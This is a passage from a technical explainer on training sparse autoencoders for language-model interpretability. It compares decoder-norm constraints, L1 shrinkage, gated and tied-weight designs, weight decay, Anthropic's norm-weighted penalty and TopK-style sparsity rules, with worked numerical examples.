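Researchers can get this common unit without constraining the decoder during training. Once an SAE with free norms is trained, they can divide each feature's decoder vector d by its length ‖d‖ and multiply the feature's activation f by ‖d‖. Training notes in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describe this conversion for SAEs that include the decoder norms in the penalty instead of fixing them. Comparing activations therefore requires adjusting the norms only after training, but the L1 penalty requires some control of them throughout training.

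Even when every decoder vector has unit length, the length of the reconstruction depends on the angles between those vectors as well as on the activations. Two features with activations of 3 and 4 together contribute a vector of length 5 if their decoder vectors are perpendicular, but about 6.1 if the cosine similarity is 0.5. Costa and Tolooshams measured the cross-terms between features in four kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In SAEs with separately learned encoder and decoder vectors, the cross-terms, ignoring their signs, added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Some lengthened the reconstruction and others shortened it, and 15–25% remained after they partly cancelled. Contributions of equal length can also have different effects on the network's output, because later layers can be more sensitive to some directions than to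 others.

The unit also depends on the scale of the network activations. *PhysSAE* standardises each neuron to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, partly because unit-norm vectors mean little if some neurons vary far more than others. Converting a decoder vector back to the original scale multiplies each entry by that neuron's standard deviation. If two neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 8), with length 8.0, and (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 6), with length 6.1. Feature activations that were comparable in the standardised space are therefore less comparable in the original one.

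### Shrinkage remains

Fixing the decoder norms makes the L1 penalty effective, but the penalty then shrinks feature activations. With a decoder norm of 1, the earlier formula puts the best activation for a single feature at p − λ/2, where the slope of (p − f)² + λf is zero. The shortfall doesn't depend on p, so at λ = 1 an activation that should be 10 becomes 9.5, a 5% error, while one that should be 1 becomes 0.5, a 50% error. When two features are active together and their decoder vectors have cosine similarity ρ, each activation instead falls short by λ/(2(1 + ρ)). At λ = 1, this is about 0.31 for ρ = 0.6 and 1.25 for ρ = −0.6. These calculations use the best possible activations for each input, which an SAE's encoder only approximates.

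The shortfall also depends on how a paper defines its loss. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of x but sum the activations. For a layer of width n, this makes the shortfall nλ/2 instead of λ/2, so with n = 512, even λ = 0.001 removes about 0.26 from an activation.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained SAE with a number γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes squared error. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. For a single feature whose activation should be 1, γ is 1/2 at λ = 1. For the small SAE used earlier, which reconstructed (3, 4) as (2.4, 3.2), γ is 0.8.

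The unit-norm constraint arguably contributes to shrinkage, along with the L1 penalty. When all decoder vectors have length 1, the sum of the activations is at least the length of the vectors' combined contribution, so a shorter reconstruction can have a smaller penalty. Longer decoder vectors would reduce the shrinkage.

Longer decoder vectors would reduce shrinkage only by weakening the pressure towards sparsity, just as a smaller λ would. The L1 penalty causes the shrinkage, and the constraint only stops the SAE from avoiding the penalty by lengthening those vectors. If λ is zero, unit-norm vectors cause no shrinkage, because only the reconstruction error is left to minimise.

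For a fixed λ, shrinkage is proportionally smaller when network activations are larger. Multiplying every input by 10 is equivalent to dividing λ by 10 and then multiplying the resulting feature activations by 10, so more features also tend to be active. The same λ can therefore produce quite different levels of sparsity in two layers whose activations differ in size.

Dividing the reconstructions by γ after training corrects their average length but can't change the directions the encoder and decoder have learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty may also make those directions worse, and they report evidence that this happens in practice. Their alternative, the gated SAE, computes two numbers for each feature. The feature is active when the first number, the gate, is positive, and the second number sets the size of its activation. The L1 penalty applies only to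 the positive part of the gate, so it no longer directly lowers the activation.

This separation could have brought back the rescaling problem, because dividing the gate's weights and bias by 100 would leave every on-or-off decision the same and reduce the L1 penalty a hundredfold. To prevent this, the loss includes a second reconstruction term, in which a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the positive gate values. Since the decoder vectors have length 1, making the gate values very small would worsen this reconstruction.

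Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each training step of a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features for a fair comparison. In typical settings, the gated SAEs eliminated shrinkage and needed about half as many active features as the ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstructions.

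## Constraining the encoder instead

Rescaling a feature changes the lengths of both its encoder vector and its decoder vector, so fixing either length at 1 would prevent rescaling. Fixing the encoder length is appealing when features write to several layers, because a CLT feature has many decoder vectors but only one encoder vector. But under an ordinary L1 penalty, an SAE with fixed encoder lengths can still shrink its activations in another way.

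### Turning the encoder vector away

A unit-norm constraint fixes the encoder vector's length but not its direction. Suppose the data contain one feature, so that x = su, where u is a unit vector and s is the feature's strength. Let the encoder vector w have length 1 and w·u = ε. The activation is then εs, and a decoder vector u/ε reconstructs the input exactly:

(εs)(u/ε) = su.

The L1 penalty is λεs, which approaches zero as the angle between w and u approaches 90°. At s = 6 and ε = 0.01, the activation is 0.06 and the decoder norm is 100, the same as if the SAE had divided the activation by 100 and multiplied the decoder by 100.

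Noise limits this evasion. The following calculation is our own, not a published result. Add independent noise of variance σ² to every entry of x. Because w has length 1, the noise in the activation also has variance σ², whichever way w points, and the decoder then multiplies that noise by 1/ε. The part of the loss that depends on ε is

σ²/ε² + λsε.

(Measuring the error against the noisy x instead of su changes this only by a constant.) The derivative, −2σ²/ε³ + λs, is zero at

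ε = (2σ²/(λs))^(1/3).

For σ = 0.1, λ = 1 and s = 6, the preferred ε is about 0.15, which puts the encoder vector 81° away from the direction it is supposed to detect.

| ε | Activation | Decoder norm | Noise error | L1 penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | 6 | 6.01 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

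Unlike the unconstrained loss, this loss has a minimum, but at that minimum the SAE still avoids 85% of the penalty. Raising λ recovers only part of it. Increasing λ eightfold halves ε, so the penalty the feature incurs rises only fourfold. Strong features avoid a larger share of the penalty than weak ones because ε falls as s increases.

Real activations do not have equal noise in every direction, and this could make the loophole larger or smaller. If one direction has less noise than the others, the encoder vector can turn towards it and pick up less noise. If the data never vary in some direction, turning towards it adds no noise at all. LayerNorm, a common normalisation step in transformers, creates such a direction by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, so before any learned scaling or shift, its output has no component along (1, 1, …, 1). A unit vector with a component ε along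 u and the remainder along an unused direction behaves just like an encoder vector of length ε. The constraint then amounts to a maximum length of 1, which does not prevent scale collapse. But in a network with many overlapping features, an encoder vector that turns away from u will usually pick up other features, and the long decoder vector amplifies that interference too. It is an open empirical question how much evasion survives in a trained SAE.

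The encoder bias can also lower the activation, without turning w away from u. If a feature is either absent or present at strength 6, setting w = u and the bias to −5 gives an activation of 1 when the feature is present, and a decoder vector of length 6 restores the full contribution. This works badly for a feature whose strength varies, since a strength of 7 would give an activation of 2 and a contribution of 12 instead of 7. A unit-norm decoder prevents both methods, because a contribution of length 6 then requires an activation of 6.

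### A dictionary with unit-length encoder vectors

We found no published sparse dictionary that fixes encoder norms, leaves decoder norms free and trains with an L1 penalty. The nearest is the cosine-scored SAE, which Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, designed for a different purpose. An ordinary encoder's response w·x depends on the length of x as well as its direction, but many transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, which discards most of the information in that length. The cosine-scored SAE therefore computes

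e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w) + b_enc,

after subtracting the decoder bias from x. Training chooses a and b. At a = 0 the response ignores the length of x, and at a = 1 it is an ordinary inner product with a unit vector, apart from the shared factor e^b. Both the encoder and decoder vectors have length 1. The SAE has no L1 penalty to evade, because it gets its sparsity from BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch.

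In one version of this design, with a and b shared by all features, removing the encoder constraint left 93% of features dead at layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-8B. According to Naihin and Stambler, features with longer encoder vectors took most of the places in the batch because no term in the loss limited the encoder norms, and the other features stopped receiving gradient.

That result does not generalise to all SAEs. The ordinary SAE in the same study, trained at layer 18, had free encoder norms and no dead features. At layer 27, giving each feature its own b left only 0.4% of features dead, also with free encoder norms. Naihin and Stambler recommend a version with both unit encoder vectors and a separate b for each feature, in which the factor e^b acts as an encoder norm. The unit-norm decoder fixes the scale of each feature in that version, so the experiments give no reason to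 think an encoder constraint could replace the decoder constraint.

### Tied weights

Another approach is to make each feature's encoder vector and decoder vector the same, which rules out turning one away from the other. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes early autoencoders that tied their weights in this way to restrict their capacity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied the idea to language models, with a single matrix M whose rows all have length 1:

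f = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀf

The paper gives three reasons for tying the encoder and decoder weights. The direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the direction that defines it, one matrix takes half the memory of two, and each feature has only one direction to interpret. The paper also normalises the rows to guard against scale collapse.

Tying would prevent plain rescaling even without the normalisation. If the bias is zero, doubling the shared vector doubles the activation and quadruples the contribution, so the output changes. With a bias, rescaling can still lower the penalty in some cases unless the rows are normalised. For example, a feature that always appears at strength 6 could have a shared vector of length 2 and a bias of −9, which gives an activation of 12 − 9 = 3 and a contribution of 2 × 3 = 6, at half the original penalty.

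Tying prevents an encoder vector from tilting away from overlapping features. In the small SAE used earlier, a tied feature 1 would need a bias of −3 or lower to stay off on the input (3, 4), and it would then miss the input (1, 0). This problem does not arise in an SAE with a single feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses such an SAE and represents the feature by one unit vector, since no other features break the symmetry between encoder and decoder.

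Trained SAEs with untied weights do learn encoder vectors that differ from their decoder vectors, as the median cosine similarity of 0.5 in Nanda's replication indicates. That doesn't show that untying the weights improves the dictionary. It makes feature absorption, a known fault of sparse dictionaries, easy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) illustrates absorption with a general feature for words starting with L that fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature is active there. In an untied SAE, the general feature's encoder vector can turn away from "lion" while its decoder vector stays the same, and the specific feature's decoder vector can supply the missing part of the reconstruction. The reconstruction is then as good as before with one fewer active feature, so the change lowers the sparsity penalty. With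 tied weights, turning the general feature's encoder vector would also change its decoder vector.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that tying the encoder and decoder weights caused no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on MLP activations, where tied dictionaries had many dead features. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. Separate matrices kept more features active, though the paper doesn't quantify the improvement.

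*The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) found a different drawback of tied weights in autoencoders with sigmoid units. When the weights were untied, the encoder shrank and the decoder grew, which kept the sigmoids in the range where they are nearly linear. Tied autoencoders could not do this, and they reconstructed greyscale images worse than a single principal component would. Scale collapse involves drift in the same direction, but here the drift was useful. An SAE would benefit less from it, since ReLU is already linear above zero.

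Tied weights do not work for transcoders. Suppose an MLP turns the input (1, 0) into the output (0, 1). A transcoder feature for this step has to read along (1, 0) and write along (0, 1). If one vector did both, it would have to point along (0, 1) to produce the output, and its inner product with the input would then be zero. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the general problem as approximating a nonlinear map between two distinct spaces, for which training must find both the vectors that select the active features and the vectors that produce the output. If the two spaces have different widths, the same vector cannot be used in both.

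Transcoders often lack even tied initialisation, in which the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and the two then train separately. Paulo and colleagues start every decoder vector at zero, so that an untrained transcoder predicts the average MLP output for every input. A unit-norm constraint on the decoder would rule out that starting point, because a zero vector cannot be rescaled to length 1. Their transcoders keep only the k largest activations and have no L1 penalty, so they do not need the constraint.

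### Weight decay on both sides

Weight decay penalises long vectors without fixing their lengths. For one feature it adds μ(‖w‖² + ‖d‖²) to the loss, where μ sets its strength. Rescaling the feature by c turns this into

μ(‖w‖²/c² + c²‖d‖²),

which is smallest when the two lengths are equal, at c² = ‖w‖/‖d‖. Its value there is 2μ‖w‖‖d‖. For example, an encoder vector of length 8 and a decoder vector of length 0.5 have squared lengths that sum to 64.25. Rescaling by 4 gives both a length of 2 and brings the sum down to 8, which is twice the product of 8 and 0.5.

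*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this balance for any unit with ReLU's scaling property, ignoring biases. The product ‖w‖‖d‖ is the same at every scale, so rescaling cannot lower the penalty. Penalizing this product also acts somewhat like an L1 penalty on whole features, and as μ increases, the best solution sets more of them to exactly zero.

The same paper shows that fixing the encoder norm ‖w‖ at 1 is also sufficient if the penalty falls on the decoder norm ‖d‖ instead of the activation. Turning the encoder vector away from u would then require a longer decoder vector and so raise the penalty.

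If the loss also has an L1 penalty on activations, the two lengths no longer balance. With the bias exempt from decay, the best scale satisfies

‖d‖² − ‖w‖² = λ × (the feature's average activation)/(2μ),

so the decoder vector stays longer than the encoder vector. Take the earlier example of a feature with an average activation of 6, now with both vectors at length 1, λ = 2 and μ = 0.001. Penalising only the decoder gave an optimum at c ≈ 18, and adding the encoder term leaves it at about 18. The encoder term even pushes slightly the wrong way, because it rewards a shorter encoder vector. Only the decoder's share of the weight decay resists scale collapse.

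Typical amounts of weight decay may also be too small to matter. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies SAEs to a model of RNA sequences, uses untied weights and a plain L1 penalty, and its training description lists weight decay but no norm constraint. It uses AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴. In the usual implementation of AdamW, the decay then multiplies the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁷ at each step, so decay alone would take about 100,000 steps to shorten a decoder vector by 1%.

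Stronger weight decay can make the encoder and decoder weights more similar. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that in a linear autoencoder with separate L2 penalties on the two matrices, the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other at every critical point, so weight decay produces tied weights without an explicit constraint. The proof doesn't cover SAEs, which have a ReLU and a sparsity rule.

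### Weight decay with a unit-norm decoder

Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tested weight penalties on SAEs in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They were concerned about reproducibility, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn different features. In most of their experiments the decoder vectors have length 1, so the decoder's part of an L2 penalty is constant. As they note, the penalty then acts only on the encoder. In this setup, it has no role in preventing scale collapse.

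Constraining the encoder norm favors encoder vectors that align with their decoder vectors. An encoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its decoder vector must be twice as long as a parallel one to respond equally strongly to the decoder direction, so its squared length is four times as large.

The first experiments used 784-pixel MNIST images, dictionaries of 1,568 features and an L1 penalty on activations. Encoder vectors were matched one-to-one between two seeds, and decoder vectors were matched separately in the same way. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. The table gives the percentage of live features that were shared. Jedryszek and Crook define a feature as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

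| | No weight penalty | L1 on weights | L2 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied initialisation, free decoder norms | 0.00% | 0.60% | 2.90% |
| Tied initialisation, unit-norm decoder | 1.74% | 14.10% | 22.50% |

(The paper's text gives 1.9% where its table has 1.74%.) The two rows differ in both initialisation and decoder constraint, so the table can't separate their effects. Still, weight decay did far less without tied initialisation and unit-norm decoders than with them. The gain also depends on the measure. With both in place, the L2 penalty lowered the share of all features that had any close match in another seed's decoder from 48% to 43%.

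The language-model experiments used the layer-3 residual stream of Pythia-70M. The dictionaries had 16,384 features, tied initialisation and unit-norm decoders, and kept only the k largest activations. Across four values of k, an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ raised the percentage of live features that were shared from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left most of the features dead. At k = 40, 1,699 remained alive, compared with all of them without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600.

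The features probably died because a feature outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, while weight decay keeps shortening its encoder vector, making it even less likely to be selected. Most of the surviving features had well-aligned encoder and decoder vectors, as expected from the argument about squared length. With BatchTopK, however, the L2 penalty lowered the cosine similarities overall, so the alignment does not follow from the penalty alone.

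To test steering, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from each SAE at k = 40, had a language model describe them, and added 5 times each feature's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model generated text from three prompts. Another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the described concept. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3%) without weight decay and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. The second total is smaller because the experiment excluded 115 of the 300 features from the regularised SAE, which had no valid description. Counting their trials as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%.

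Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from ending up with a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features and no weight decay would test that, but they leave the comparison to future work.

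## Multiplying the penalty by the decoder norm

Weight decay limits decoder length through an extra term with its own coefficient. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published a remedy that needs no extra term. The SAE recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) leaves the decoder norms free and changes the loss to

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖,

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. Each activation now counts in proportion to the length of the vector it multiplies. The product f_i‖d_i‖ is the length of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

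Dividing f by c and multiplying d by c gives (f/c)(c‖d‖) = f‖d‖, so rescaling no longer changes the penalty. In the earlier example of a feature contributing a length of 6 at λ = 2, the penalty is 12 whether the activation is 6 or 0.006. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) calls this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty and notes that it makes a constraint on decoder norms unnecessary.

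### The same optimum in other units

Each feature of an SAE with free decoder norms can be rescaled so that its decoder vector has length 1, without changing the reconstruction on any input or the norm-weighted penalty. When every ‖d_i‖ is 1, the norm-weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty, so the result is a unit-norm SAE with the same loss as the original. Every unit-norm SAE is also allowed in the free-norm problem and has the same loss under both penalties. The two problems can therefore reach the same loss values, including the lowest. The best free-norm solutions are the best unit-norm SAEs with each feature rescaled by any positive factor.

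The one exception is a feature whose decoder vector has length zero, since no rescaling can bring that vector to length 1. Such a feature adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so a unit-norm SAE can match it with a feature that never activates.

The L1 penalty therefore has the same drawbacks as in the unit-norm problem. For example, an isolated feature is still reconstructed with a magnitude that is λ/2 too small, and one feature's activation can still be split between duplicates without increasing the loss.

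As with exact L0, the loss is the same at every scale, so the final decoder norms give no information about the network. A little weight decay on the encoder and decoder vectors would determine the scale, and the two vectors would end up equally long, but Anthropic didn't use any.

### Converting a trained SAE

After training, Anthropic rescales the SAE so that each decoder vector has unit norm, which simplifies later analysis. The conversion multiplies each feature's encoder vector and encoder bias by its decoder norm, divides the decoder vector by that norm, and leaves the decoder bias unchanged. The table shows a feature with a decoder norm of 0.5 on the input (3, 4), with λ = 2.

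| | As trained | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Encoder bias | −2 | −1 |
| Decoder vector | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activation | 8 | 4 |
| Contribution | (2.4, 3.2) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| Plain L1 penalty | 16 | 8 |
| Norm-weighted penalty | 8 | 8 |

The converted feature is feature 3 of the small SAE used earlier. It also stays off on the same inputs as before conversion. On (1, 0), for example, the encoder's sum is negative both before conversion (−0.8) and after (−0.4).

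This step can still be necessary after training with a unit-norm constraint. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs differ between random seeds, trains with unit-norm decoder vectors on normalised inputs. After training, it builds the mean and standard deviation of the original data into the SAE's weights so that the SAE can work on raw activations. This changes the decoder lengths, so it finally normalises the decoder again and rescales the encoder weights and bias to compensate.

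### Why training can still differ

Two methods with the same best solutions can produce different dictionaries, because SAE training is not convex and a finite run may not reach the optimum.

With plain L1, the unit-norm constraint has to undo the reconstruction error's pull towards longer decoder vectors at every step. The norm-weighted penalty needs no projection or renormalisation because it adds a gradient, λ times the feature's average activation, that pulls the vector towards a shorter length. The two pulls are equal once the activations have settled at their optimum. In the earlier example, with a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (−1, −0.5), the penalty would then add (0.6, 0.8) and leave (−0.4, 0.3), the same gradient that the unit-norm method gets by removing the parallel part.

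Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, ‖d‖² − ‖w‖² − b² grows steadily with the plain L1 penalty but stays constant with the norm-weighted penalty, because rescaling then leaves every term of the loss unchanged. If the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and the bias starts at zero, this constant is zero, so ‖d‖² stays equal to ‖w‖² + b² for each feature.

Free norms also change how fast a feature's encoder and decoder learn, measured by how far one training step moves them after the SAE is converted to unit norm. Under plain gradient descent, a feature with decoder norm s turns its decoder direction 1/s² times as fast as a feature with norm 1, and its converted encoder vector moves s² times as fast. At s = 0.1, the direction learns a hundred times faster and the encoder a hundred times slower. Adam largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, which reduces both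 factors to about ten. Free norms therefore let these speeds differ between features and change during training, which a unit-norm decoder prevents.

Anthropic started the decoder vectors in random directions with a norm s between 0.05 and 1, suggested 0.1 for most cases, and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. About half the features are then active on a typical input before training, and their contributions add up to roughly s²m/(2n) times the input, for m features and n network activations. With 131,072 features and 512 network activations, that factor is about 1.3 at s = 0.1, close to the ideal of 1, but 128 at s = 1. At s = 0.1, a dictionary eight times as large would raise the factor to about 10, which fits Anthropic's observation that the initial reconstruction error increased with dictionary size. A unit-norm SAE could start from the same reconstruction with encoder vectors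 of length 0.01, so free decoder norms aren't necessary for this, but they make it easy to start with small, tied weights.

The cosine-scored SAE described earlier shows how much such choices can matter. In one version, each feature has its own learned exponent for the length of the input. Naihin and Stambler found that learning these exponents directly killed 67% of the features within one 500-step training window, while learning a shared exponent plus an offset for each feature kept every feature alive. Both methods can represent the same exponents unless something else restricts the offsets. But this architecture has no L1 penalty, so we can't use the result to predict whether switching from fixed to free decoder norms would help or hurt.

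### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic believed that removing the constraint on decoder norms and weighting the penalty by the decoder norm was the most important change to its recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team no longer reset dead features, yet fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, meaning they had not activated in 10 million samples. It had trained dictionaries with millions of features without problems, whereas the older recipe had often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical features at large sizes.

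It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the penalty, because other parts of the recipe changed too. Besides using the tied initialisation, Anthropic scaled each dataset so that the average input had length √n, raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, lowered the learning rate over the last 20%, and limited the size of each gradient. Anthropic said it had not ablated every decision, and asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

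The two versions of the L1 penalty have the same optima, and neither penalizes two copies of a feature more than a single copy, so the change in penalty is unlikely to have directly caused the drop in near-duplicates. Any effect it had would have to come through training. The drop may also have come from no longer resetting features, since features reset to fit similar inputs start out alike.

The published results cover small models, with 131,072 features and 200,000 training steps in each run. These are the runs at λ = 5, which Anthropic suggests as a default:

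| What the SAE reconstructs | Average L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, one-layer model | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| MLP activations, layer 2 of a four-layer model | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Residual stream, layer 2 of a four-layer model | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. On the residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced average L0 from 82 to 9 and loss recovered from 95.7% to 83.9%. The recipe works, but none of the published runs uses a unit-norm decoder, so we can't tell from them what the norm weighting contributed.

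L0 was also unstable between runs. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The team judged changes by whether they lowered the training loss, though it acknowledged that a low loss was not the final goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that correlated inputs and alternative dictionaries can prevent an SAE from recovering the true concepts, so even an unbiased estimate of the activations would not guarantee that the SAE had found them.

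### The penalty in gated SAEs

In the LessWrong discussion of the gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a reader asked how to avoid the unit-norm constraint and reported that letting the norms vary had slightly improved performance. Rajamanoharan replied that his team had replaced the L1 term with the sum of the positive gate values, each multiplied by its decoder norm. This removed the need to constrain the norms or reset dead features, leaving an ordinary training loop.

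The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction became marginally worse than with the original loss. Rajamanoharan added that this applied only to a like-for-like comparison, with Anthropic's other improvements, such as tied initialisation and the gradual increase in λ, in both versions. This matters because comparing Anthropic's whole recipe with an older one would mean crediting the penalty with gains from the other changes.

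The gated version has an extra reconstruction term, which trains the gate through a frozen copy of the decoder. Rajamanoharan found that unfreezing the decoder in this term worked about as well as keeping it frozen and also freezing the decoder norms in the sparsity penalty. Both did better than freezing the decoder in only one of the two places.

The gradients suggest why. The norm-weighted penalty tends to shorten the decoder vectors. It also shrinks the gate values, and the extra reconstruction term compensates by lengthening the same vectors. Once the gate has settled, the two effects cancel on average. Freezing the decoder in both terms removes both effects, but freezing it in only one leaves the other unopposed, and the norms drift. With the original L1 penalty and unit-norm decoder, by contrast, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that unfreezing the decoder made performance worse.

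*Jumping Ahead* tested both versions of the gated loss in dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on 8 billion tokens of activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the original loss needed periodic resetting to train effectively, while the norm-weighted loss did not. Together with the LessWrong comments, this is the best available evidence on what the penalty itself does. Weighting the penalty by the norm made training easier and kept more features alive, but did not improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This is roughly what one would expect if the two losses have equal optima, because the optimum limits how good the trade-off can get, while features die during training.

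One of the LessWrong comments seems harder to reconcile with equal optima. Rajamanoharan wrote that changing the sparsity penalty had reduced shrinkage in standard SAEs and given a "decent boost" to loss recovered at low L0, though his team had not evaluated interpretability. He may have meant Anthropic's norm-weighted penalty, but he also said that the team had not combined the penalty in question with gating, whereas it had combined the norm-weighted one with gating.

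If he did mean the norm-weighted penalty, the finding is still compatible with the proof. The best solutions have the same shrinkage at the same λ, but researchers usually compare SAEs at the same L0. If free norms help training find a sparser dictionary, a given L0 can be reached with a smaller λ, which causes less shrinkage. A unit-norm run that stops further from its optimum could also show more shrinkage than the theory predicts.

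The norm-weighted penalty did not eliminate shrinkage. At the default λ = 5, an isolated feature falls 2.5 short of its ideal contribution. In the April recipe, Anthropic listed shrinkage as an area for improvement, and two months later it attributed the large gains of newer SAE designs mainly to reducing shrinkage. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that shrinkage mattered less. When they corrected the activation sizes of a standard SAE but kept its encoder and decoder directions, they closed only a small part of the gap to a gated SAE.

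### Norms in the 2025 recipe

Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 recipe. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published in January of that year, describes a setup for SAEs and crosscoders that uses JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero unless the encoder's sum exceeds a learned threshold. The decoder norms are still free, and the loss for one input is now

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(4 f_i‖d_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − f_i)‖d_i‖,

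where y is the vector to reconstruct, which may differ from the input, and θ_i is the threshold of feature i.

The first penalty applies tanh, which levels off at 1, to four times the product f_i‖d_i‖. Contributions of length 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give values of 0.38, 0.96 and 0.999, so the sum comes close to counting the features that contribute more than a small amount. Including the norm keeps the penalty the same when f_i shrinks and d_i lengthens to match, whereas this rescaling could lower a tanh penalty on f_i alone.

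This penalty also causes much less shrinkage. At λ_S = 20, which Anthropic suggests as a default, any feature with a contribution above 1 incurs a penalty of almost exactly 20. Activating an isolated feature then lowers the loss only if its ideal contribution exceeds about √20 ≈ 4.5, where tanh is so flat that the shrinkage is negligible. The choice of tanh is a little surprising, because Anthropic describes an experiment from early 2024 in which replacing L1 with tanh improved the trade-off between sparsity and error but made the features significantly less interpretable. The 2025 update does not report an interpretability comparison for the new recipe.

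The second penalty, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies only to inactive features and has a coefficient of λ_P = 0.000003. Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead features. The published formula subtracts the activation f_i from the threshold, but f_i is zero for every inactive feature, so the term as written would not directly push the encoder to activate those features. Judging by the name, the formula should probably use the encoder's sum before the threshold instead. The penalty would then increase as the sum falls further below the threshold, and its gradient would push the feature towards activating.

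Multiplying by the decoder norm makes this term unchanged by rescaling too, provided that the threshold shrinks along with the encoder weights. But training can then lower the penalty on a feature that never fires by shortening its decoder vector, which does nothing to make the feature fire again. No other gradient opposes this, because the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

Anthropic also credits the new initialisation with avoiding dead features. It sets the encoder biases so that roughly 10,000 features fire on each input at the start of training. For SAEs, the encoder begins as the decoder's transpose times n/m, which stops the initial reconstruction from growing with dictionary size. The team had not extensively ablated this recipe either, but the additions suggest that the norm-weighted penalty alone was not enough to keep features alive in the new setup.

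The 2025 update repeats the formulas for converting a trained SAE to unit norm, but these formulas omit the threshold, which has to change by the same factor as the encoder weights. Suppose the feature in the conversion table had a threshold of 5. Before conversion, its encoder sum is 8, so the feature is active. Conversion lowers the sum to 4, so leaving the threshold at 5 would switch the feature off. Multiplying the threshold by the decoder norm of 0.5 lowers it to 2.5 and keeps the feature on.

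## Sparsity rules that count features: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

An L1 penalty, whether or not it is weighted by decoder norms, limits the number of active features only indirectly. Since 2024, many SAEs have controlled that number directly. Shrinking every activation then has no benefit, but the relative scale of features can still affect which ones are active.

### Three kinds of cutoff

TopK computes the encoder's sum for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adapted the rule from a 2013 autoencoder and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. The main loss is just the squared reconstruction error, because the rule fixes L0 at k.

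*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which pools the activations from a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest. An input can have more or fewer than k active features, as long as the batch averages k. An input's active features therefore depend on which other inputs share its batch. To avoid this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches.

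JumpReLU, which Anthropic's 2025 recipe also uses, keeps the encoder's sum only if it exceeds a learned threshold θ, with a separate θ for each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0,

so each active feature costs λ, whatever its size.

| Rule | Cutoff during training | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | One per input, shared by all features | Exactly k |
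| BatchTopK | One per batch, shared by all features and inputs | k on average |
| JumpReLU | One per feature | Varies, with an average that depends on λ |

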